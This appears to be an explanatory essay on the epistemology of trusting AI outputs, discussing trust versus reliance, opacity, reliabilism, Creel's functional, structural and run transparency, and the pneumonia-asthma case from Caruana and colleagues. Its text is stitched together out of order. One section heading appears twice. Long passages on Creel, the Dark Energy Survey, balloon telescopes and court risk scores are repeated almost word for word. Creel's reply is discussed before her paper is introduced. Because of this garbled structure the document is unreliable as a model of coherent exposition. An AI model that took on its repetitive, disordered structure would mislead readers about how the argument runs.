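# Do transparency, explainability and accuracy justify trusting AI? The standard view and its critics

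## What is it to trust an AI's output?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask when a person has good grounds for believing an AI system's output. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, makes this question hard. A program adjusts itself to many examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand, and often nobody can explain how the finished system gets from a given input to a given output. The phrase "trustworthy AI" has spread through policy and research since the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines for it in 2019, but philosophers still disagree about whether a machine is the sort of thing anyone can trust.

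Suppose a patient shows a doctor a dark mole. The doctor photographs it and runs the image through a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, here "malignant" and "benign". The classifier labels the mole malignant, but the doctor, going by eye, would have left it alone. On a test set of photographs with known diagnoses, the classifier got 95 out of 100 correct. But neither the doctor nor the company that made the classifier knows why it gave this mole that label. Should the doctor believe the label?

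The 95% is the classifier's accuracy, the share of correct outputs on a given test set. Its reliability is its tendency to give correct outputs across the cases in which people use it. The doctor needs reliability because this patient's mole was not in the test set. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, give a similar example in which they find it obvious that a system with an accuracy near 95% on cancerous moles is more reliable than one near 35%. They add that accuracy is not the only relevant factor.

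### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the other party that make this trust well placed. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients presumably trusted her, although she did not deserve it. People make the opposite error when they refuse to believe a competent doctor out of prejudice about the doctor's race or sex.

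Another, less obvious mistake is to trust something trustworthy for a bad reason. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on misplaced trust, describes a patient who follows the advice of a sound medical AI merely because it is convenient to use. The patient benefits, but the same habit would lead them to trust a bad system just as easily if it were equally convenient. Many philosophers therefore think that it matters not only whether the classifier deserves belief, but also why the doctor believes it.

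Trust involves more than reliance. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates this with two examples. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and his plan for next Monday relies on her doing so again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to Dr Smith because he is confident that she will help, as she has looked after him for 15 years. Both men rely on someone to act in a certain way, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on.

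Philosophers commonly analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", a phrase Durán and Pozzi take from Katherine Hawley, but disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier located it in the other person's good will, as opposed to their dependable habits. Karen Jones added that we expect the other person to be moved to act by the very thought that we are counting on them. For Russell Hardin, I trust you when I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. Hawley herself proposes commitment. Other writers point to obligation, and say that I trust you to do something when I hold that you ought to do it, whereas reliance requires only a prediction that you will.

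Feeling betrayed, rather than just disappointed, is a rough sign that a person trusted something instead of merely relying on it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists a computer that will not start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch. These disappoint their owners and users, but nobody can sensibly feel betrayed by them. A good record is not enough to justify trust either. Ryan borrows from Nancy Potter the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His conduct may be faultless as long as the sanctions hold, and his staff can rely on him, but they would be wrong to trust him.

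Ryan and Hatherley both conclude that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense, because a machine has no good will and cannot care that someone is counting on it. It also cannot bear responsibility. If a classifier misses a melanoma and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital. Ryan grants that AI can satisfy "rational" accounts of trust, on which trusting is just predicting that the other party will perform, but regards this as reliance rather than trust. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers shift responsibility onto the product.

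Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents leaves room for trustworthy medical AI. Philip Nickel holds that trusting such a system means giving it discretion to answer medically important questions, which does not require the machine to have feelings.

This dispute matters little, though, to the doctor with the photograph. Even if the doctor can only ever rely on the classifier, the doctor must still decide whether to believe that the mole is malignant, and can do so on good or bad grounds. In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado calls the attitude at issue epistemic trust, a term taken from Torsten Wilholt, which means trust in a source strictly for its capacity to provide information. Alvarado argues that this is the only kind of trust AI could deserve, and leaves open whether AI deserves it.

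In the doctor's case, epistemic trust means believing that the mole is malignant, or acting as if it were, because the classifier labelled it malignant, without checking independently. A doctor who sends a tissue sample to a laboratory and waits for the result before believing anything has used the classifier's output as a reason to run a test, but has not trusted it. Anyone who sides with Ryan can call trust of this kind "reliance" instead, but it needs the same justification.

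Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, whom Hatherley quotes, argue that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and more reliable source should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it. If they are right, ignoring the machine and going by eye is not the safe default that it appears to be. But their argument applies only if the doctor knows that the machine is the better judge, and in 2019 she had little evidence for that. Hatherley cites a review from that year by Liu, Faes and colleagues, whose search for comparisons of deep learning systems with clinicians returned 31,587 articles. Only 14 of them compared the two on the same test data.

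### Opacity

Most discussions of the problem start from the fact that no one can follow what the classifier does. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the usual definition of this opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all.

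On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. A program can be opaque to a doctor but not to its programmer, or opaque this year but not next year. Humphreys holds that when scientists can currently solve equations only by brute computation, the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions. Opacity is also hard to escape on this definition, because a process is opaque to anyone who is ignorant of just one relevant element.

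Humphreys says that which elements are epistemically relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may regard a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. With scientific instruments, there is an old dispute over whether users must know what happens between input and display to know that the display shows something real. Because the definition leaves relevance open, calling the classifier opaque does not yet show that the doctor should doubt it. Someone who thinks that only the classifier's record of right and wrong answers bears on belief can reply that its internal numbers are not epistemically relevant.

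Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a difficulty he called the "anthropocentric predicament." Durán and Pozzi apply the point to deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple numerical units and are the natural choice for a task like sorting photographs of moles. Nobody can stop such a network mid-run and state its full condition, and it is also exceptionally hard to work out its next step or reconstruct the previous one.

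Humphreys's definition leaves out where opacity comes from. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, separates three sources:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and states deliberately conceal how their algorithms work.
- **Lack of technical skill.** Most people cannot read code.
- **The character and scale of machine learning.** Systems of this kind are hard to follow because of how they work and how large they are.

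The doctor may face all of these kinds of opacity at once, and they call for different remedies. If the manufacturer guards the classifier as a trade secret, a regulator could force it to publish. If the doctor never learned to program, a colleague who did could help. Neither remedy would remove the opacity of machine learning itself. The manufacturer's own engineers have the code and every number in the network, and they still cannot explain why the classifier labelled this mole malignant.

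This difference is easy to miss because "transparency" can mean either the first remedy or something much more demanding. In policy documents it often means disclosure, the readiness of a company or government to share information with the public. Durán and Pozzi instead use the word in an epistemic sense, to mean knowledge of how a system produces its outputs. The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides this into knowledge of the algorithm, of the code and of the particular run. A company could disclose everything it has about the classifier and still leave the doctor with almost no knowledge of how it produces its outputs.

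### Reasons and reliable processes

Suppose now that the doctor does believe the mole is malignant. What would make the belief justified? Epistemologists have disagreed about this since before anyone asked the question about software.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism as the view that a person must have, or be able to get, some form of access to the basis of a justified belief. On this view, the doctor must be able to cite something on reflection, such as an irregular border on the mole or a published trial of the classifier. A doctor who can't is not justified, however good the classifier is.

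Externalists deny that access is necessary. Goldman (1979) reached the best-known version of their view, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation often produce error, whereas perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection mostly produce truth. Goldman proposed that the justification of a belief depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning that process's tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Even good reasoning gives false results from false premises, so for reasoning and memory he required only that true inputs lead mostly to true outputs, and that the input beliefs themselves be justified.

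On this theory, justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because people make fewer mistakes when they look closely and take their time. Justification also does not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. The classifier's errors on 5 photographs in every 100 therefore don't by themselves prevent the doctor from being justified in believing its output.

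Unlike the internalists, Goldman claims that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. His example is someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence. This person could not defend the belief, yet it still seems justified. Suppose two doctors use the same classifier. One has read the trials, while the other believes its labels out of habit and has never wondered how good they are. An internalist will count only the first doctor as justified, but a reliabilist can count both if the classifier is reliable.

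The second doctor is a harder case for reliabilism than this suggests, partly because of a restriction in Goldman's paper. He limited the relevant processes, "with some hesitation", to events within the believer's nervous system, but the classifier runs outside the doctor's head. The doctor's own process is something like "believe whatever label appears on the screen", and its reliability depends on a machine the doctor may know nothing about.

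We can also describe the process more or less broadly. The doctor may be believing medical software, believing this classifier, or believing this classifier about dark moles photographed in poor light. Each description may have a different success rate, and Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing among them. He also left it vague whether a "tendency" to produce truth means the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or how the process would do in merely possible cases.

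Goldman discusses a practice similar to the doctor's habit, that of inferring that something is true whenever the Pope asserts it. If the Pope were infallible, the practice would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman observes that we still would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. He suggests excluding such cases by counting only processes that can take beliefs with any content as input. It is at least unclear whether a bare rule of believing the classifier does any better than the rule about the Pope. On reliabilism, the doctor's belief may be justified, but this does not follow automatically from the 1979 version.

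### Internal to the mind and internal to the algorithm

Juan Durán applies reliabilism to algorithms and gives the words "internal" and "external" a second use. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls justification through transparency "internal to the algorithm" because it depends on surveying the algorithm's inner workings. As Durán defines it, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone or something shows, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, is "external to the algorithm". It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can inspect the algorithm's inner workings.

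When epistemologists call a justification internal, they mean internal to the believer. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee distinguish two versions of this view. On one, justification depends on what the believer has special access to, and on the other, it depends on what is in the believer's mental life. The numbers inside a neural network are external on both versions, because they are not part of the doctor's mental life and the doctor cannot learn them by reflection.

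We can then ask whether a piece of evidence for the mole's label concerns the inside of the classifier and, separately, whether the doctor has that evidence. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Evidence about the classifier's inner workings | Evidence from outside the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor has it** | The doctor has studied an account of how the photograph led to the label | The doctor has read a trial of the classifier on new patients |
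| **The doctor does not have it** | An engineer has traced the path to the label and told nobody at the clinic | A regulator has tested the classifier and the doctor has never heard of the results |

Several arguments go wrong by confusing the two questions. A doctor who cannot see inside the classifier can still have an accessible reason to trust its output, such as a published trial, and an internalist can accept that reason regardless of how the network processes the pixels. So the doctor's inability to see inside the classifier does not show that the doctor is unjustified by internalist standards.

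Goldman's case of forgotten evidence concerns what a believer must be aware of, so it doesn't show that nobody needs to look inside the black box. It leaves open whether the people who vouch for a classifier should establish its reliability by testing it or by examining how it works internally. An externalist could consistently insist that they examine how it works.

Durán's two definitions are hard to compare because they differ both on whether the person must have reasons and on whether the evidence can come from outside the algorithm. The definition of justification by transparency requires the person to have reasons. The working definition of computational reliabilism does not, so, read literally, it counts a doctor who believes labels out of habit as justified, provided that the algorithm is reliable. Someone who dislikes that result may object only to the missing requirement and still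 accept evidence from outside the algorithm. Adding the requirement would be easy, and the doctor would then have to know of evidence that the classifier is reliable, but not how it works.

The positions that Durán opposes, together with the appeal to accuracy alone, can be called the standard view. They offer the doctor three different grounds for belief. The transparency answer is that the doctor is justified in believing the label if it is possible to know how the classifier turned the photograph into the word "malignant". The explanation answer is that the doctor is justified if given an account of why this particular mole got this label, in terms a doctor can understand and assess. The accuracy answer is that the doctor is justified if the classifier has scored well enough on test cases, whatever goes on inside it.

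## Why should knowing how a system works justify trusting it?

Creel concedes in her reply that some opacity in complex systems will never go away. But she argues that Humphreys, like Lenhard and Winsberg, treated one kind of transparency as the only kind. If that kind is unattainable, scientists may still be able to get another that is good enough for their task.

### Explaining results and catching errors

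Creel observes that scientists, programmers and the public all want transparency. Doctors, for example, often decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even when studies have found that the programs reduce errors. But people can want things that would not help them judge whether an output is true, so Creel gives two reasons why these groups are right to want transparency.

Scientists want to know how a system works partly because they want to explain things. On some leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism behind it, including its parts and how they act on each other. Someone who knows only a program's inputs and outputs cannot do this. A physicist who hopes to learn new physics from how a network sorts collisions has to know which features of the collisions the network uses.

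This reason concerns understanding more than belief. The doctor wants to know whether the mole is malignant, and could have excellent grounds for believing that it is without knowing the mechanism, just as people believe thermometers without knowing why mercury expands.

The other reason, detecting errors, bears directly on whether to believe a system's output. Creel uses the word "artifact" for a result or behaviour that the designers of a system did not expect or want. Suppose a simulation of the early universe produces a strange pattern. It may be a discovery, or it may come from a bug. Scientists often have no independent way to check, because they turned to the computer when no other method would work. They can still examine how the program produced the pattern. The argument is weaker where an independent check exists. For the mole, for example, a laboratory can examine a tissue sample.

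### Three kinds of transparency

Each of Creel's three kinds of transparency is knowledge that even a skilled programmer with full access to the code may lack. She sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. With ordinary software, somebody usually has this knowledge, because a programmer chose an algorithm and then wrote code for it. Climate modellers can lose it gradually as they add kludges, which are patches justified only by the fact that the program did not work without them. A kludge can't be defended as a representation of how raindrops form, for example, or as a standard statistical method. After enough kludges, the modellers' original description of the algorithm may no longer match what the program computes.

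Machine learning can rule out functional transparency from the start. Creel's example is genetic programming, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best at a task, swaps pieces between them, changes other pieces at random and repeats the process. The resulting program may be long and unintuitive, and no person chose its algorithm. A neural network involves two algorithms. Engineers wrote and understand the training algorithm, but nobody can state the one that training produces, which sorts moles into "malignant" and "benign".

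Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Two programmers can write very different code for the same algorithm, so a person can know the algorithm perfectly and still be wrong about the code. For example, the programming language Python has ready-made integration functions that accept several types of data but may not treat each type as the programmer expects. When this happens, the function still returns a number and gives no error message. The programmer may reread her own code and find nothing wrong, because the problem is a mismatch between her expectations and code that other people wrote.

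Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which studies the expansion of the universe, found errors of this sort in two standard cosmology software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They implemented the same model with both packages and compared the results, which led them to coding errors, including errors in integration, that other cosmologists had not known about.

Creel uses this case to show what structural opacity can hide. It also gives the other side some support, because the scientists discovered that something was wrong by comparing two sets of results. A cosmologist could have made that comparison without reading any code, and would have had reason to doubt at least one set. The scientists needed the code to find and correct the mistakes.

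Humphreys suggested that to know how the code works, people must be able to break a model down into steps, "each of which is methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with others". He also described opaque processes as too fast for humans to follow. Creel thinks speed is irrelevant, since a person can examine a fast calculation after it has finished, and sees size as the real obstacle. Some computer-aided proofs go through thousands of cases, and a person might not be able to check every step of a program that long in a lifetime.

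A person can trace all of a system's calculations without understanding how it works. Someone who has all the numbers in a small neural network can follow an image from neuron to neuron and predict the label, but may still have no idea how much each neuron contributed or why another network gives a different answer. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed testing whether a person can work through all the calculations behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel similarly objects that the person might follow a path that immediately ends in an error message, which would reveal very little about the rest of the program. She concludes that structural transparency requires understanding how the parts of the program work together, as an engineer might show in a diagram.

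Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, astronomers use telescopes on balloons to measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays can hit the electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1. This corrupts the data even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. The teams therefore use circuits that are less sensitive to cosmic rays and can detect and repair flipped bits.

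Creel's other example of a problem at this level is the "risk scores" that American courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. The scores predict whether a defendant will offend again, and they often depend on the number of prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group than another for the same crimes, the scores will reproduce this bias. To detect it, a person has to know how the data came about and how the program uses them, because reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal it.

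This stretches the idea of transparency quite far, because how the police choose whom to arrest is a fact about policing, not about what went on in a computer. A critic of transparency could accept everything Creel says about the risk scores and call it evidence from outside the algorithm. Durán, who rejects the transparency view, also counts sound data collection among the signs that an algorithm is reliable.

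Creel claims that each of the three kinds of transparency can occur without the others. The cosmologists knew which model they were computing with CLASS and CAMB but not how the code went wrong, so they had functional transparency without structural transparency. A person who traces a small neural network step by step can have structural transparency without functional transparency. The balloon astronomers could know both the algorithm and the code but lack run transparency, because they could still miss a flipped bit.

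Creel's example of run transparency without the other two kinds is DeepDream, a Google visualisation tool. Researchers wanted to know which features led an image-recognition network to label a picture "dumbbell". They started with random noise and altered it repeatedly, keeping the changes that the network rated as more like a dumbbell. The pictures showed dumbbells with pieces of arm attached. The researchers suspected that the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel thinks they would probably not have discovered this from the network's correct answers alone. They still could not say which neurons to change, and researchers usually deal with such problems by retraining the network on better pictures. The discovery was real, but calling it run transparency is a little odd, since the pictures reveal a general tendency of the network and not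 what happened in one run.

The example also raises the question of who decides what counts as an error. An arm is a useful clue that a photograph shows a dumbbell, but the researchers counted the arm as a mistake because they already had a view about what a dumbbell is. Creel points out that detecting artifacts depends on such judgements, so looking inside a system is not enough to settle whether it is working properly.

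If the three kinds are independent, achieving one does not guarantee the others. Humphreys had expected that breaking a model into steps would also make the whole understandable. Lenhard and Winsberg wanted to know which component is responsible for a model's successes or failures. Creel shows why that is not enough, using a model that the economist Ray Fair published in 1978, in which a strong economy gets the ruling party re-elected. The model's successful predictions can be attributed to one factor, the economy, but the model does not explain how a strong economy wins votes.

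### The asthma rule

The pneumonia study is probably the best case for transparency, because the fault it exposed could have killed people and an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught it. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried using machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reanalyzes some of the same data.

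Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

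The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

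The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had learned this pattern, the neural networks had surely learned it too. They could fix the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

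Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to get readability and accuracy together. They used a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, with 46 facts about each patient. They trained their model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each xⱼ is a fact about the patient, such as age, and the curve fⱼ gives the number of points that fact adds to or subtracts from the risk. The last sum is for pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can see exactly what each curve contributes on its own. Each extra point more than doubles the odds of death, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

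The finished model had 56 terms, few enough for a person to look through. With an AUC of 0.858, it was also slightly more accurate on this problem than logistic regression (0.843) and two methods that combine many decision trees and are much harder to read (0.846 and 0.849).

The asthma pattern turned up again, but this time anyone could remove it by deleting one term or redrawing one graph. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected that the cause was the same as for asthma, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The entry was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

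The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem with asthma. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore tend to score better than one that did not. The error would appear only when hospitals started acting on the predictions.

The researchers could also have found the problem without looking inside the neural network, by inventing pairs of patients who were identical except for asthma and comparing the network's predictions for them. But someone would have had to think of testing for asthma. The readable model includes a graph for asthma, which people can see whether or not they suspected anything.

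Reading the rule was also not enough. The researchers recognised it as dangerous because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. They could have missed a false pattern that looked medically plausible. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, not causes. For example, the risk in their model jumps at age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out that the second was an artifact of the model.

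Larger models are also harder to read. The same paper uses a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. That was too many to go through, so the paper looks at the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor can still see why the model gives a particular patient a high risk, but checking the whole model for another asthma rule would take a lot of work.

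### Does anyone hold the view that Durán rejects?

In the pneumonia study, people looked inside a model and found a reason to distrust it. An inspection that finds no faults can also be a reason to trust a model, but only to the extent that the inspector would have noticed a fault if there had been one.

Under Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output "just in case" two conditions hold. Someone or something must show the output's "path-dependency", meaning how it resulted from the steps of the algorithm, and the person must have reasons to believe that it really came about this way. Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so the definition makes transparency both sufficient and necessary for justified belief.

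The asthma rule is a counterexample to the first claim. Suppose a doctor reads the rule and confirms that the program applied it to her asthmatic patient. She knows how the program reached its output and has good reasons for that belief, so according to the definition she is justified in believing that her patient is at low risk. But the researchers in the 1990s valued readable models because reading this rule gave them grounds to reject it. I doubt any defender of transparency would disagree with them.

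## Why should knowing how a system works justify trusting it?

The case for transparency begins with the ordinary expectation that we can check the evidence for a claim. When a colleague tells the doctor that the mole is malignant, the doctor can ask what she noticed. If she mentions the irregular border, the doctor can check whether the border is irregular and whether irregular borders are associated with melanoma. *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, applies this expectation to software. Three of the six ethical concerns it identifies with algorithms are about the quality of evidence.

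Evidence is inconclusive when it consists of correlations, which at best make a conclusion probable. Even if most moles with a certain pigment pattern are malignant, this one may be harmless. Evidence is misguided when it comes from poor or unsuitable data, for instance if the classifier was trained almost entirely on photographs of pale skin and this patient's skin is dark. Evidence is inscrutable when nobody can follow the connection between the data and the conclusion. The Council of Europe, in *Common ethical challenges in AI*, considers it reasonable to expect this connection to be intelligible and open to scrutiny whenever people use data as evidence.

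One answer is that inscrutability makes the other two faults hard to detect. A doctor who cannot see how the photograph led to the label cannot tell whether the label depends on a weak correlation or on the wrong kind of training photographs. But this makes transparency a means of finding faults, and there may be other means. A trial on patients with dark skin would also expose the gap in the training data, and the people running it would not need to know anything about the network. So defenders of transparency need cases in which looking inside a system reveals a fault that testing would have missed or found too late.

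### Should scientists give up on transparency?

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), defends transparency against philosophers of science who had advised researchers to stop insisting on it. She begins with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Its detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Physicists have considered giving this job to deep neural networks, which would be faster. But nobody could then reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare".

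Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this literature uses, argued in 2004 that where people cannot remove the opacity, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He thought scientists should then treat the link between a model and its results as a black box and improve the model by trial and error.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, were similarly pessimistic about climate models. They held that the complexity of these models makes "analytic understanding", the ability to say how much each part of a model contributes to its successes and failures, extremely difficult or even impossible. A global climate model joins sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, vegetation and other systems, which act on one another throughout the simulation. If the result is wrong, a modeller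 cannot simply check the cloud sub-model separately, because it behaves differently in combination with the others. Programmers also add "kludges", patches that make the whole model run but have no basis in theory. These are hard to remove because other parts of the model come to depend on them.

O'Loughlin (2023) replies in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that climate modellers do trace errors to their sources. When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research put new emissions data into their model, the surface temperatures came out too high. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the part that produces clouds, since cloud formation depends on aerosols, the fine particles in the air.

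Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that this does not establish exactly how much the cloud component was to blame. But O'Loughlin objects that such a strict standard would rule out every diagnosis, whatever modellers achieved. O'Loughlin also notes that Lenhard and Winsberg's examples of failure all come from projects that compare dozens of models from different institutions. Diagnosis may be hard there because nobody knows all the models well, even if each model's builders understand it reasonably well.

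In her reply, Creel concedes that some opacity in complex systems will never go away. But she objects that Humphreys, like Lenhard and Winsberg, treated one kind of transparency as the only kind. If that kind is out of reach, scientists may still be able to get another kind that is good enough for their task.

### Explaining results and catching errors

Creel observes that scientists, programmers and the public all want transparency. Doctors, for example, often decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even when studies have found that the programs reduce errors. But people can want things that would not help them judge whether an output is true, so Creel gives two reasons why they are right to want transparency.

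One reason to want to know how a system works is that scientists want to explain things. On some leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts of the mechanism behind it and how they act on each other. Someone who knows only a program's inputs and outputs cannot do this. A physicist who hopes to learn new physics from how a network sorts collisions has to know which features of the collisions the network uses.

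This reason has more to do with understanding than with belief. The doctor wants to know whether the mole is malignant, and could have excellent grounds for believing that it is without knowing how the system works, just as people believe thermometers without knowing why mercury expands.

The other reason, detecting errors, bears directly on whether to believe a result. Creel uses the word "artifact" for a result or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. A strange pattern in a simulation of the early universe may be a discovery, or it may come from a bug. Scientists often have no independent way to check, because they turned to the computer when no other method would give them an answer. They can still examine how the program produced the pattern. The argument is weaker where an independent check exists, as with the mole, where a laboratory can examine a tissue sample.

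### Three kinds of transparency

Each of Creel's three kinds of transparency is a kind of knowledge that even a skilled programmer with full access to the code may lack. She sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of training.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. With ordinary software, somebody usually has this knowledge, because a programmer chose an algorithm and then wrote code for it. Climate modellers can gradually lose it by adding kludges, which are fixes included because the program did not work without them. A kludge can't be justified as a representation of a physical process, such as how raindrops form, or as a standard statistical method. After enough of these fixes, the modellers' original description of the algorithm may no longer match what the program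 computes.

Machine learning can rule out functional transparency from the start. Creel's example is genetic programming, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best at a task, swaps pieces between them, changes other pieces at random and repeats the process. The winning program may be long and unintuitive, and no person chose its algorithm. With a neural network, engineers wrote and understand the training algorithm, but nobody can state the algorithm that training produces, such as the procedure that sorts moles into "malignant" and "benign".

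Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Two programmers can write very different code for the same algorithm, so a person can know the algorithm perfectly and still be wrong about the code. Python, for example, has ready-made functions for integration that accept several types of data but may not treat each type as the programmer expects. The function then returns a number and no error message. If the programmer rereads her own code, she may find nothing wrong, because the problem is a mismatch between her expectations and code that other people wrote.

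Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which studies the expansion of the universe, implemented the same model with two standard cosmology software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison led them to coding errors in the packages, including errors in integration, that other cosmologists had not known about.

Creel uses this case to show what structural opacity can hide. The case also partly supports the other side, because the scientists discovered that something was wrong by comparing outputs, which they could have done without reading any code. They needed the code to find and correct the mistakes. A cosmologist who had seen only the two sets of results would have had reason to doubt at least one of them.

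Humphreys suggested that to know how code works, people must be able to break a model down into steps that are methodologically acceptable both individually and together. He also described opaque processes as too fast for humans to follow. Creel thinks that speed is irrelevant, because a person can examine a fast calculation after it has finished, and that the real obstacle is size. Some computer-aided proofs go through thousands of cases, and a person might not be able to check every step in a lifetime.

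Even a complete trace of a computation may not explain it. Someone who has all the numbers in a small neural network can follow an image from neuron to neuron and predict the label, but may still not know how much each neuron contributed or why another network gives a different answer. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a test of whether a person can work through all the calculations behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel makes a related objection to this test. The path a person follows might be the one that immediately ends in an error message, which would reveal very little about the rest of the program. She concludes that structural transparency requires understanding how the parts of the program work together, as an engineer might show in a diagram.

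Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, astronomers use telescopes on balloons to measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays can hit the electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1. This corrupts the data even if the algorithm and code are faultless. The teams therefore use circuits that are less sensitive to cosmic rays and can detect and repair flipped bits.

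Creel's other example of a problem at this level is the "risk scores" that American courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. The scores predict whether a defendant will offend again, and they often depend on the number of prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group than another for the same crimes, the scores will reproduce this bias. To find it, a person has to know how the data was produced and how the program uses it, because reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal the bias.

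This stretches the idea of transparency quite far, because how the police choose whom to arrest is a fact about policing, not about what went on in a computer. A critic of transparency could accept everything Creel says about the risk scores and call it evidence from outside the algorithm. Durán rejects the transparency view but also counts sound data-collection practices among the signs that an algorithm is reliable.

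Creel claims that each of the three kinds of transparency can occur without the others. The cosmologists knew which model they were computing with CLASS and CAMB but not how the code went wrong, so they had functional transparency without structural transparency. A person who traces a small neural network step by step has structural transparency without functional transparency. The balloon astronomers could know both the algorithm and the code but still miss a flipped bit, in which case they would lack run transparency.

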